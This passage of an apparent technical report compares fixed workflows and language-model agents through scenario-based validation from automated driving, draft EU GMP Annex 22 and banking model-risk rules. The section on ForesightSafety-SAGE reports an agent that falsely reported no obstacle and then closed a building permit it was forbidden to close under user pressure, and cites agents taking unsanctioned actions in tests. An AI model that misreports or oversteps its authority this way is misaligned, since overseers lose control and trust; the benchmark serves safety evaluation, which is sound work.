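Checks without prepared fixes performed only slightly better than a general plan. Liu and colleagues observed that the agent tended to repeat its first error when it had to find its own fix. The prepared fixes came from earlier successful runs on the same groups of tasks, so they mostly helped with problems the agent had already seen.

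A language model judged the outcomes, and a human agreed with only 78% of the 45 judgements audited, so the percentages are approximate. GPT-4o is also an old model, but Li and colleagues likewise attributed most failures on business tasks in their more recent tests to agents that did not recover from a problem, so newer models still have this weakness.

### Which part of the dispute each study tests

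| Study | What varied | Model | Stability of the task | Main measures | Question tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulz and colleagues | Script or agent | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Stable website | Accuracy, time, cost, change after a week | Which does better on ordinary cases? |
| Průcha and colleagues | Script or agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | Two stable tasks, one with expected changes | Success, running time, set-up time | Which does better on ordinary cases and known changes? |
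| Xu and colleagues | Written procedure or compiled steps | Three main models | Stable simulations | Cases resolved, repeated success | Does it help if code controls the order of steps? |
| Milsom | Vague or specific instructions | GPT-4o | Stable simulated office | Checkpoints passed, tasks completed | Does clearer prompting help? |
| *D-GARA* and *RealGUINoise* | Normal or disturbed interface | Several | Deliberately disturbed | Completion; *RealGUINoise* also measured safety | How much do disturbances harm agents? |
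| Liu and colleagues | Plans, checks and prepared fixes | GPT-4o | Varied details and websites | Successful runs | Can an agent recover without prepared fixes? |

None of the studies in the table compares a script with an agent on a change that the script's author had not foreseen, so none estimates *h*. To estimate it, researchers could test both finished systems on cases that neither developer had seen. They would need to count correct results, escalations and silent failures separately, since a workflow that escalates every unusual case avoids errors on those cases without resolving any.

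## Scenario-based validation and hazards nobody has listed

Developers of automated cars also have to test finished systems on cases they have not seen. Nobody can list every situation a car will meet on public roads, so engineers have looked for ways to describe and sample situations, and to judge how much danger remains in those they have missed.

### How many miles would be enough

The most direct test is to drive the cars in ordinary traffic and count the crashes. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far the cars would have to go. Their benchmark was the American death rate in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If an automated fleet has driven *n* miles without a death, it has shown with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than the benchmark when

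(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 275 million miles

This applies the rule of three to miles instead of runs. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive the required distance. A larger fleet would finish sooner but would still have to drive the same total number of miles.

A fleet that does have fatal crashes must drive much further. To estimate its death rate to within 20%, at the same confidence, testers would have to observe (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the benchmark rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles.

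| What the test should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if none occur in the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers' (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

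Even these figures are optimistic, because they are based on a known and constant death rate for human drivers, and that rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries before cars go on sale.

### Surprises that keep arriving

Developers also use test drives to find faults and fix them. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) uses two invented cases to show how little this may achieve. In both, a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles.

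| | A few kinds of surprise | Many rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one given kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds met during the test | Nearly all, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises once developers fix those | Much longer, because few kinds remain | 1.01 million miles |

In the second case, developers fix about 1,000 kinds of surprise and 99,000 remain, so the car is barely safer. To halve the rate of surprises, they would have to encounter half of the kinds, which would take about 69 billion miles of driving. A distribution like this, in which very rare events together make up much of the total, has a heavy tail.

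Nobody has shown that road hazards follow such a distribution. Koopman put a question mark after the term on his slide, and *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a summary of his argument, states only that a heavy tail could prevent developers from reaching acceptable safety by driving until something fails and then fixing it. Testers can look for signs of a heavy tail by counting the surprises they have met exactly once, as the estimators of unseen paths do. In the first case there would be almost no such surprises, while in the second nearly every surprise would be new.

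A surprise can come from an unusual combination of ordinary things. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a self-driving car should stop, let the person cross, and then drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car has to wait until the worker turns it round. Pedestrians, poles and stop signs all appear in any reasonable set of training data, but this combination may not. Koopman also warns that retraining may not fix a known fault, citing a news report about a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses.

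### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

Engineers needed a method that did not depend on mileage alone. ISO 26262, the older safety standard for vehicle electronics, mainly covers malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which a car can lack even when every part works as designed. For example, a camera may work perfectly while the software processing its images mistakes a pedestrian in a yellow coat for a road sign. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the system handles them safely.

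| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The system passes tests of these scenarios | Engineers must change the system or keep it out of these scenarios |
| Unknown | The system would cope, but nobody has checked | The system would cause harm, and nobody has identified the danger |

The aim is to shrink both unsafe areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026), engineers following the standard look for triggering conditions, the specific circumstances that expose a weakness in the system and lead to a hazard. They then verify that the system handles the known hazards, and use methods such as simulation and randomised scenarios to search for unknown ones. Finding a hazard moves it from unknown-unsafe to known-unsafe, and a successful fix makes it known-safe.

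Engineers can also shrink the unsafe areas by narrowing the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which an automated system is meant to work, such as motorways in daylight and dry weather. If the car never drives in snow, its developers don't have to list the hazards of snow, including those they would have missed. The restriction works only if the car detects when snow begins to fall and can stop safely or hand over control.

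### One driving case at three levels

In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) proposed describing scenarios at three levels of detail. One of these, the functional scenario, uses ordinary language so that experts can discuss it. In their example, a car follows a truck around a curve in the right lane of a two-lane motorway.

A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range. The curve becomes a radius of, say, 400 to 1,000 metres, and each lane has a width. "Follows" becomes the condition that the truck is further along the lane than the car. Engineers can add how often each value occurs in real traffic and how the parameters depend on one another. For example, tight curves may have wider lanes. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a car manufacturer that derived logical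 scenarios for an automated lane-keeping system from a United Nations regulation.

A concrete scenario fixes one value for each parameter, such as a radius of 600 metres, a lane width of 3.6 metres and a truck 45 metres ahead. A simulator or test track can run a scenario only when these values are fixed. The scenario becomes a test case when engineers add pass/fail criteria, as *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) explains. In this example, the car might have to stay in its lane and never come within 30 metres of the truck.

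A continuous range contains infinitely many values, so testers have to choose which ones to try. They can divide a range into classes that should behave alike, test values on either side of a boundary, and combine parameters systematically. Menzel and colleagues acknowledge that these techniques do not determine how much coverage is enough. Koopman raises the more basic objection that simulations and closed test tracks try only the things somebody has thought of.

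### A scenario catalogue for the business-customer agent

The payments firm could describe its agent's work in the same way. The case of Okafor Trading, the company that came back after being dissolved, is a functional scenario. Under the firm's policy, a person should review any business with less than two years of continuous trading.

| Part of the method | Example for the payments firm |
|---|---|
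| Operational design domain | New accounts for companies on five named national registers, with documents in English and at most six owners |
| Functional scenario | A company that was dissolved and later restored applies for an account |
| Logical scenario | Gap in filings: 6 months, 1, 2, 4 or 10 years. Time since restoration: 1 week, 12, 23 or 25 months. Owners: 1, 2, 4 or 6. Sanctions service: normal, slow or failing on the first call. Register status: "restored" or "active" |
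| Concrete scenario | Gap of 4 years, restored 23 months ago, 2 owners, service fails on the first call, status "active" |
| Possible triggering condition | The status "active" leads the agent to skip the filing history |
| Acceptance criteria for the concrete scenario | The agent sends the file to a reviewer and opens no account |

The values 23 and 25 months lie on either side of the two-year limit. The listed values make 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 480 concrete scenarios, but 25 well-chosen ones are enough to include every pair of values at least once. The firm would have to run each one several times.

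The firm also needs a criterion for the whole logical scenario. It could require that the agent wrongly approve fewer than 1% of restored companies that need a review. By the rule of three, about 300 different cases without a wrong approval would support an error rate below 1%, if the firm samples them in the proportions in which such companies apply.

Ordinary code can check the register, language and number of owners before the agent starts, and send anything outside the domain to a reviewer. It cannot check a condition it has no data on. If the firm wrote "no outsider controls the company" into the domain, someone or something would have to read the contracts to check it.

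Real applications can extend the catalogue. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how engineers match recorded motorway drives to existing logical scenarios and create new ones where necessary. The firm could sort its trajectories the same way and have a person read any that don't fit the catalogue. However, a restored company listed as "active" would look like an ordinary one unless somebody had retrieved its filing history.

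Language models can help people think of more hazards. *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a case study on emergency braking at the chip maker Qualcomm, where engineers using a language model identified 20% more hazardous scenarios than they did by hand. Hodge and colleagues have one model propose scenarios and another criticise them before a simulator runs them. Their software then generates variations on the scenarios that exposed problems, along with some quite different ones. A longer list is useful, but engineers can't tell from its length how many hazards are still missing.

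### A thousand generated scenarios

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) applies automated scenario generation to language-model agents. It defines 16 kinds of failure, including an agent misunderstanding what the user wants, drifting from the original goal and exceeding its authority. For each kind, it specifies how the failure arises, what a safe and a risky course of action look like, and how a simulated user might press for the risky one.

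Experts wrote seven complete scenarios for each of the 16 kinds, and GPT-5.4 used them as models to generate 100 more of each kind. Another language model scored the generated scenarios, and automatic rules removed faulty ones and limited repetition of similar subjects and tools. This left 60 generated scenarios of each kind, which brought the total to 1,072 with the experts' seven included. Two people checked 160 of the generated scenarios for realism, correct labelling and suitable tools, and 96% of their judgements were passes.

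In one building-permit scenario, a summary lists all inspections as complete, but the original records show a fire-safety inspection still pending. The agent may read the records and prepare a recommendation but must not close the permit. In the published run, the agent read the records and then reported that it had found no obstacle. After the simulated user pressed it to hurry, it closed the permit.

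Jia and colleagues ran 12 models on every scenario under two sets of instructions, one expressing trust in the agent and the other warning it about prohibited actions. This produced 25,728 runs of up to four exchanges each. GPT-5.4 judged whether each run was unsafe.

On average, 47.1% of runs were unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below 10%, while Llama 3.3 70B exceeded 80%. Runs with misleading information were unsafe most often, at 77.9%. The warnings helped most models, but had less effect on failures caused by misleading information, outside pressure or long tasks. Models with fewer unsafe runs generally also made more progress on their tasks, so caution did not explain their results.

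Every scenario contains a known temptation and a simulated user who pushes the agent towards it, so the 47.1% does not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. The judgements are also uncertain. In a sample of 160 runs labelled by people, two annotators agreed on 80%, and individual annotators agreed with GPT-5.4 on about 78%. This agreement is high enough to distinguish a model below 10% from one above 80%, but not two models a few points apart.

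A limit on the length of test runs can hide a hazard. In a separate comparison using five models and 180 scenarios, Jia and colleagues raised the maximum run length from four exchanges to ten. The share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% to 49.4% overall, and from 62.9% to 80.0% in scenarios about instability during long tasks.

Because people defined all 16 kinds of failure in advance, the generated scenarios mostly explore known hazards in more detail. They may expose an unexpected triggering condition for one of these failures, but they are unlikely to reveal a new kind. Agents do behave in ways that nobody listed. In August 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents had taken unsanctioned actions during test runs.

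### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Kalra and Paddock could measure exposure in miles and compare self-driving cars with human drivers, but agents have no agreed unit of exposure. If two agents each make one wrong approval in 1,000 applications, but one uses three tool calls per application and the other six, the second looks twice as safe per call. Applications would be a sensible unit for the payments firm, but not for a company whose agent writes software. The firm would also have to measure its human reviewers' error rate before it could claim the agent does better.

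Failures are also harder to count than in driving. A death on the road rarely goes unnoticed, although Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported. A wrongly approved company may use its account for years before anyone discovers the mistake, and it's possible nobody ever will. A run of cases with no known mistakes is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than the same number of miles with no known failures.

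A car acts on the world mainly by steering, braking and accelerating, and engineers can predict its motion. Tools give an agent a much wider range of actions. The payments firm's agent can write any message to an applicant, and a general database tool would let it change records in ways that no scenario describes. Each new tool requires new scenarios, including ones that combine it with the existing tools. Removing a tool narrows the range, much as excluding snow narrows a car's domain.

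Fraudsters may deliberately look for an agent's weak points, whereas some hazards that cars face, such as bad weather, arise by chance. Suppose that one honest applicant in 10,000 submits a document that makes the agent skip the ownership check. A random sample would put the risk at 0.01%. Once fraudsters discover the trick, they can use it in every application and share it with others, so the firm can't assume that a rare triggering condition will stay rare. Cars can be attacked too, since researchers have made recognition software mislabel images by altering them slightly, but most road users are not trying to cause a crash.

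The model may also change before the evidence is complete. To show that fewer than one application in 10,000 ends in a wrong approval, the firm would need about 30,000 applications without an error. At 10,000 applications a year, that would take three years, and the provider might withdraw the model in that time. Jia and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot of particular versions. Car makers also update their software, but they have traditionally controlled its development. Feakins and colleagues point out that a company using a general-purpose model has no control over the model's training data or training decisions.

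In other respects agents are easier to test. The firm can copy its agent and run thousands of simulated applications at once, without endangering anybody. At five cents a run, 30,000 runs would cost $1,500. The results would hold only as far as the simulated applicants, documents and tools resemble the real ones. The firm could check that resemblance by comparing the simulations with a sample of actual applications.

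### The same test for fixed workflows

The four areas of ISO 21448 apply equally to a fixed workflow. Okafor Trading's application was an unknown-unsafe scenario for the payments firm's workflow until someone at the firm noticed the problem, even though all the code was visible. If unusual companies have a heavy-tailed distribution, adding a branch for each one that turns up will improve the workflow as slowly as fixing individual surprises improves Koopman's second car.

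An agent may avoid some of these failures by recognising what the restoration means, but it can also create hazards when handling ordinary applications. For example, it can approve a typical company without a sanctions screening if no precondition prevents it. Testers of the workflow can therefore look for hazards mainly in unusual inputs and in the step that reads the documents, while testers of the agent must also look for unusual behaviour on common inputs.

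Both designs depend on passing unfamiliar cases to people. Operators of automated taxis employ remote assistants to handle such cases. Koopman argues that this is safe only if the car asks for help when it needs it, the assistant understands the situation and has enough time and control to resolve it, and the assistant rarely makes a mistake. He regards the first condition as a major unsolved problem, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. A workflow's rules reliably escalate unfamiliar values, but only in the fields it reads. An agent might detect a problem in any document it opens, but it may also miss the problem or decide to continue anyway.

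Scenarios written by outsiders could also supply the unseen cases needed to compare the two designs. Suppose that, out of 50 cases, the workflow escalates 40 and wrongly approves 10, while the agent resolves 35 correctly, escalates 5 and wrongly approves 10. Both have 10 silent failures, but the agent leaves reviewers 5 cases instead of 40. The workflow's failures would be easier to correct, though. The firm can confirm that a new rule works, but it would have to run the agent many times to find out how often the agent follows a new instruction.

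## Validating computer systems in drug manufacturing

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules require drug manufacturers to formally document that a computer system works as intended, before they use it and after every change to it. Inspectors check that they have kept the evidence. In July 2025, European regulators published a draft of their first GMP rules specifically for AI, which would exclude language models from the uses that most affect patients.

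### From intended use to periodic review

Suppose that a company makes tablets and sterile injections at four sites. Operators report every deviation, meaning a departure from the approved process, and a computer system classes it as minor, major or critical. A critical deviation blocks the release of the affected batches until the quality unit, the department that approves or rejects products and procedures, has investigated. In the system's first version, operators tick boxes on a form and ordinary code assigns the class. The company could validate that system in seven steps:

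1. It describes the intended use: what the system does, who uses it and which decisions depend on it.
2. It writes numbered requirements that a test can confirm or refute, such as "12. A critical deviation blocks every affected batch."
3. It assesses the risk of each requirement failing: how badly a patient could be harmed, how likely the failure is and whether anyone would notice.
4. It writes tests with their expected results, links each test to a requirement, and runs them. For requirement 12, a tester enters a critical deviation that affects two batches and tries to release both. The links also expose any requirement without a test.
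5. The quality unit reviews the results, including any failures and their explanations, and approves the system for use.
6. Under change control, anyone who wants to alter the system must describe the change first, so that the company can decide which tests to repeat.
7. At set intervals, the company reviews incidents, past changes and access rights to confirm that the evidence still applies.

EU Annex 11, which covers computerised systems, calls for risk management throughout a system's life cycle, traceable requirements and periodic evaluation. In the United States, the regulation on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, requires validation, time-stamped audit trails and, where appropriate, checks that enforce the permitted order of steps. A fixed workflow enforces that order in its code, while an agent loop would need preconditions on its tools. GAMP 5, a guide from the pharmaceutical engineering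 association ISPE, scales the validation work to the risk and to how much of the software is custom-made. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach in its computer software assurance guidance for medical device makers, which lets them test low-risk functions without a detailed script.

A system is in a validated state as long as the evidence gathered in testing still applies to the system in use now. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, calls this a claim about continuity between the system tested yesterday and the one running tomorrow. That continuity is easy to show for the tick-box system, because its code stays the same until somebody changes it. But a validated system can still be wrong about a kind of deviation that the form doesn't include.

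### What the draft annex covers

The new rules would form Annex 22 of the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines. Inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted them with PIC/S, a cooperation scheme for medicines inspectorates in and beyond Europe. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, they accompany a revision of Annex 11. European Pharmaceutical Review notes that Annex 11 was last substantively updated in 2011 and was not written with machine learning in mind.

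PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* applies to models that are trained on data and have a critical use, meaning a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models must be static, so they may not adapt their performance during use by incorporating new data, and deterministic, so identical inputs always produce identical outputs. The draft states that, "following the above", it does not apply to generative AI and large language models, and that "such models should not be used in critical GMP applications".

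The two limits, that a model be static and deterministic, do not fully explain why the draft excludes language models by name. A language model with fixed parameters is static, and suitable serving software can make some of these models repeat their outputs exactly, which would satisfy both limits. Determinism is also a weak guarantee of quality. A deterministic classifier gives one report the same class every time, but it may give a different class to a report that describes the same event in other words.

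Language models may still do non-critical work if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the outputs are suitable. The table shows how the draft would apply to different versions of the deviation system, assuming the classification is a critical use.

| How the system assigns the class | Position under the draft |
|---|---|
| Code applies written rules to a form | Outside Annex 22, but subject to Annex 11 |
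| Code sends the report to a static, deterministic classifier | Permitted if it meets the annex's requirements |
| Code sends the report to a classifier that keeps learning | Should not be used |
| Code sends the report to a language model | Should not be used |
| A language model chooses which records to read, then assigns the class | Should not be used |

The draft therefore excludes both the open agent loop and a fixed workflow with a generative step from critical uses. The company could use the language model for a different task, such as finding similar past deviations for a human investigator. Whether that task is non-critical would depend on how directly its output affects the decision, and the draft includes no method for judging this.

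The draft does not use the word "agent". Drapeau suggests classifying an agent by properties the draft does define. An agent is generative if it uses a language model, dynamic if it adapts during use, and probabilistic if it can take different paths on two runs of the same task. The first property alone excludes the agents discussed here.

An agent that saves notes for later runs would be harder to classify by the second property. The glossary defines a static model as one whose parameters have been finally set, which could describe this agent's language model. But the scope section requires that performance not adapt to new data during use, and the notes may make it adapt. If the final annex admits some language models, it will need to specify whether "static" refers to the model or the whole system.

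### Test data the model has not seen

Even if regulators lifted the exclusion, a language model would have trouble meeting several of the draft's other requirements. Drapeau identifies four that are hard to apply as written: independent test data, explanation, confidence thresholds and configuration control.

The draft forbids using test data to develop, train or validate the model. Staff who have seen the test data should stay out of training, or work on it only in a pair with a colleague who has not. Without these rules, a model might score well because it had memorized the answers. A company that buys a language model usually can't inspect the training data, so Drapeau concludes that the company cannot prove its test cases, or functionally identical documents, were absent from that data.

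He probably overstates the problem for confidential records. The draft allows a company to collect test data after training has finished. A deviation report written after the model's release can't have been in its training data, though an older public document could have been. The company also has to keep the reports away from anyone who writes the model's instructions, because writing them is part of development.

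An agent can also find the answer during the test. Suppose the company tests it on deviations that the quality unit has already classified, and one of its tools searches the deviation archive. The agent may look up the official class. In the fixed workflow, the programmer decides what the model reads and can leave the official class out. For the agent, testers have to remove the answer from every record its tools can reach, including emails and meeting minutes that mention it.

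Collecting enough test data is a problem for any model. Under the draft, every relevant subgroup should have enough test cases to calculate the model's performance with adequate statistical confidence, but the draft sets no number. Four sites and three classes of deviation, for example, would make 12 subgroups. By the rule of three, each would need about 300 reports processed without an error to support an error rate below 1%, or 3,600 in all. A site with ten critical deviations a year would take 30 years to collect 300 reports of them. The draft does not recommend filling such gaps with data from generative AI and requires any such use to be fully justified, which would make it harder to use automatically generated scenarios as formal evidence.

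Subgroups matter in practice. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool classified deviations. The quality team approved every classification, and each looked reasonable. A periodic review then compared the sites and found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site medium or low, including some that should have been high. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, but this one did packaging. It looked for familiar words such as "sterile" and gave a low score when it didn't find them. A test with a subgroup for each site could have exposed the fault before anyone used the tool there.

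The draft also calls for the company to describe all common and rare variations in the input before testing. In the fixed workflow, the language model's input is a deviation report. An agent's input includes whatever its tools return, so the description would have to cover maintenance logs, laboratory results and every other record the agent might open. Even for the workflow, nobody can list all the rare variations, but the company at least knows which documents to study.

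### Explanations and confidence scores

During testing, the system should record which features of the input contributed to each decision, and someone should review whether they are relevant. The draft names SHAP and LIME, two methods for estimating how much each feature mattered. LIME makes small changes to an input, measures how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results. Such a review might have shown how much weight Bhandari's tool gave to the word "sterile".

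The draft calls for evidence about features, not for a language model's account of its own reasoning. Drapeau objects that such an account may not be faithful, and the experiments on chains of thought support him. If a workflow's reading step returns one of three classes, testers can get evidence about features by deleting words from a report, running the step again and seeing whether the class changes. The draft's glossary describes LIME as a method that can approximate any black-box model. Such tests take many runs, especially if the output varies when the input stays the same, and they are much harder to interpret when the output is a long text.

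These tests are also harder to interpret when the model chooses the steps. If testers delete the word "filter" from a report, the agent may no longer open the filter's maintenance record and may search for something else instead. Any change in the final class would then reflect both the missing word and the resulting change in which records the agent read.

Under the draft, the system should log a confidence score with each prediction where applicable, and the company should consider having it return "undecided" when the score is very low. Suppose a classifier handles 1,000 reports and gives 900 of them scores above the company's threshold. People review the other 100. If 1% of the 900 are classified wrongly, that review misses nine errors. Using a threshold this way works only if the classifier gives lower scores to the reports it is likely to get wrong.

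Drapeau points out that a language model's token probabilities do not measure whether a statement is true. This is less of a problem for a step with only three possible answers, because the company can check on its test data whether the model's wrong answers tend to have lower probabilities. An agent produces many outputs in a run, with no single score for the whole run. The two records it has read may justify high confidence that a deviation is minor, while a third record it has not opened shows the same fault in five earlier batches.

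### Keeping the tested configuration

The draft requires the company to put the model, the system around it and the process it supports under change control before deployment. Staff must document every later change, decide whether to retest, and justify any decision not to. The company must also monitor the model for unauthorised changes.

A provider that hosts the model may change the model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters without telling the company, which then can't decide whether to retest. Drapeau concludes that companies have to address this in their contracts before they can do so in their procedures.

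This difficulty comes from who controls the model, not from how it generates text. A company that runs an openly available language model on its own computers can keep the same files for years, but could not freeze even a simple classifier that belonged to a supplier. An agent does add parts to control, because a new tool, a reworded tool description or a wider permission can change which steps it takes. In the fixed workflow, connecting a new database has no effect until a programmer writes a step that uses it.

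The draft also requires a model's acceptance criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. This is difficult for every kind of model. Drapeau writes that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the people who do the work now, so the company would have to test its human classifiers before it could replace them.

### Variable assays and qualified people

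Drug manufacturers have long validated processes whose results vary. A cell-based potency assay, for example, measures a drug's strength by its effect on living cells, which does not give identical results each time. Manufacturers accept this because they have measured the variation, set limits and checked that the assay stays within them. They also rely on people, whose judgement varies from day to day, so they train and qualify them for specific tasks, monitor their performance and assign important decisions to a named person. Drapeau uses both examples to argue that a manufacturer can have assurance in a process that is not deterministic.

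Drapeau finds a closer model in the aseptic process simulation, which tests whether a factory can fill sterile containers without contaminating them. Operators fill the containers with a nutrient medium instead of the drug and carry out every intervention the real process requires. Any microbes that get in can grow in the medium. The result applies to the room, the equipment and the people together. Drapeau proposes to qualify each combination of person, AI system, version and use in the same way. If any of these changed, the company would have to reassess the qualification.

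This approach would suit an open agent loop better than the draft, because it assesses the outcome without requiring the agent to take a predictable path. But the comparison with assays has limits. If an assay's results scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 20%, the average of four independent results has a standard deviation of 10%. Repetition does not help if a language model misreads a deviation report the same way every time. An assay also measures one defined quantity, while an agent may meet an unlimited range of texts and situations.

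The proposal also depends on the version staying the same, so it doesn't solve the problem of unannounced updates. And it relies on reviewers, who may miss errors, as Drapeau acknowledges. He recommends testing whether reviewers working under realistic time pressure can spot faults such as an invented reference, an altered fact or a system that has gone beyond its intended use.

Such a test would not have helped Bhandari's client, because no single classification looked wrong. The fault became visible only when somebody compared several months of results. Two clauses of the draft allow a company to test a model less if a person makes the final decision, provided that the company monitors that person's performance and keeps records. Depending on the risk, the person may have to check every output. These clauses do not override the exclusion of language models. Bhandari's case shows that even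 a company that checks every output also needs to review the totals regularly.

A narrower AI tool can already pass validation. In a press release, Catalyx (2026) announced the validation of a tool that photographs a production line between products, compares the images with a correctly cleared line and shows any difference to an operator. Staff make the final decision. The company gives no error rates, so the announcement is evidence only that one manufacturer accepted the tool.

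### The workshop on guardrails

The draft drew about 1,300 comments, according to Bhandari. ISPE asked the regulators to set expectations for dynamic and probabilistic models in critical uses instead of excluding them. Many respondents opposed a categorical ban on specific technologies and preferred rules based on risk, according to GMP Publishing's report of a 2026 talk by EMA's Brendan Cuddy. Many of them would benefit from looser rules, but the objections above show that the exclusion is hard to derive from the draft's own principles.

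EMA held a two-day workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. According to EMA's announcement, *Good manufacturing practice*, experts were to present evidence in an open session on the first day, and the drafting group was to review it in private on the second. EMA was still considering the results of the consultation and wanted advice on guardrails and other ways to control the risk.

EMA's questions to the experts covered much of the dispute over agents. It asked how far guardrails can reliably prevent or contain invented data and wrong recommendations, and how they can remain effective when the underlying model changes. It asked what evidence would justify relying on guardrails, and what happens when the manufacturer does not control them. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. EMA's *Draft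 agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics to speakers from industry and professional associations, although EMA had also invited academics and other regulators.

Drapeau doubts that regulators would hold such a workshop if they did not intend to reconsider the exclusion, but he notes that this is his own interpretation. EMA expected the workshop to produce a report, and its announcement does not commit the agency to any change.

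Drapeau found no final version of Annex 22 as of 11 August 2026, and Pharmaceutical Online reports that it was still a consultation draft on 4 November. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) schedules delivery of the final text to the European Commission for the fourth quarter of 2026, together with the revised Annex 11. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, put publication in early 2027. In December 2026, manufacturers still have to plan around a draft whose most disputed clause may change.

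### A warning letter about AI agents

The FDA has not proposed a similar exclusion. Drapeau describes draft guidance from January 2025 in which the agency asks companies to follow seven steps to assess whether an AI model is credible for a defined use. The agency has also applied its existing rules to a company that relied on AI agents.

On 2 April 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The company had told inspectors that it used AI agents to help comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created drug specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how to make each product. The FDA found that the company had not adequately reviewed these documents, in violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications.

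The company had also sold drugs without validating its manufacturing process. When inspectors pointed this out, it replied that it had not known about the requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it. This omission was a silent failure, because someone could have checked every sentence the agent wrote and still missed it unless they already knew that the law requires process validation.

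The letter is limited evidence about agents in competent factories, because inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. Whether an agent or a fixed workflow chose the steps also makes no difference to the case, since the same documents would have needed the same review. According to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026), it was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI.

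If the company resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any agent output or recommendation. The FDA did not explain how thorough that review must be. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) asks whether a company may review less once it has shown that a tool is reliable, and warns that without an answer, staff who could be held responsible have little reason to review less. An agent that writes 200 pages in an hour saves little time if someone has to check every page as carefully as a new employee's first draft.

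## Model risk rules in banking and change control for medical devices

American banks have more freedom than drug manufacturers to decide how they test a computer system. From 2011 to 2026, banks worked under supervisory guidance on model risk, the harm that can result when a bank relies on a faulty model or misuses a sound one. In this guidance, a model is a quantitative method, such as a formula that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. The Federal Reserve wrote the guidance with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced the guidance with a version that excludes generative and agentic AI.

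### How a bank validates a model

Suppose a large bank uses the payments firm's check on new business customers. Statisticians built the bank's risk score from records of past customers, and a score of 40 to 69 is supposed to mean a 2% chance of fraud within two years. Under the 2011 guidance, validating the score has three parts.

The first is conceptual soundness, for which a validator examines why the developers chose the inputs, what they assumed, and whether the companies in their data resemble those now applying. If the score treats the founding date as the start of continuous trading, the validator should ask when that assumption fails. Asking this could have exposed the fault that let Okafor Trading through.

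Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened later. If the bank approved 600 companies with scores of 40 to 69 two years ago, it should expect about 12 frauds. Suppose it finds 27. Chance alone would produce 27 or more in fewer than one in 5,000 such samples, so the bank should recalibrate or rebuild the score. The comparison leaves out companies the bank turned away, because nobody knows what they would have done with an account. It also misses undiscovered fraud.

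In ongoing monitoring after launch, the bank checks whether its customers, products or data have changed in ways that make the score less accurate, such as a sudden increase in applications from an industry that was rare in the old records.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get the model changed. A validator lacks independence if their bonus depends on the launch date, and lacks influence if the developers can ignore their findings.

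The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps all of these elements but allows more variation in how banks carry them out. It says that comparing some models with other models may be more practical than examining their underlying theory. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, the guidance suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely until then.

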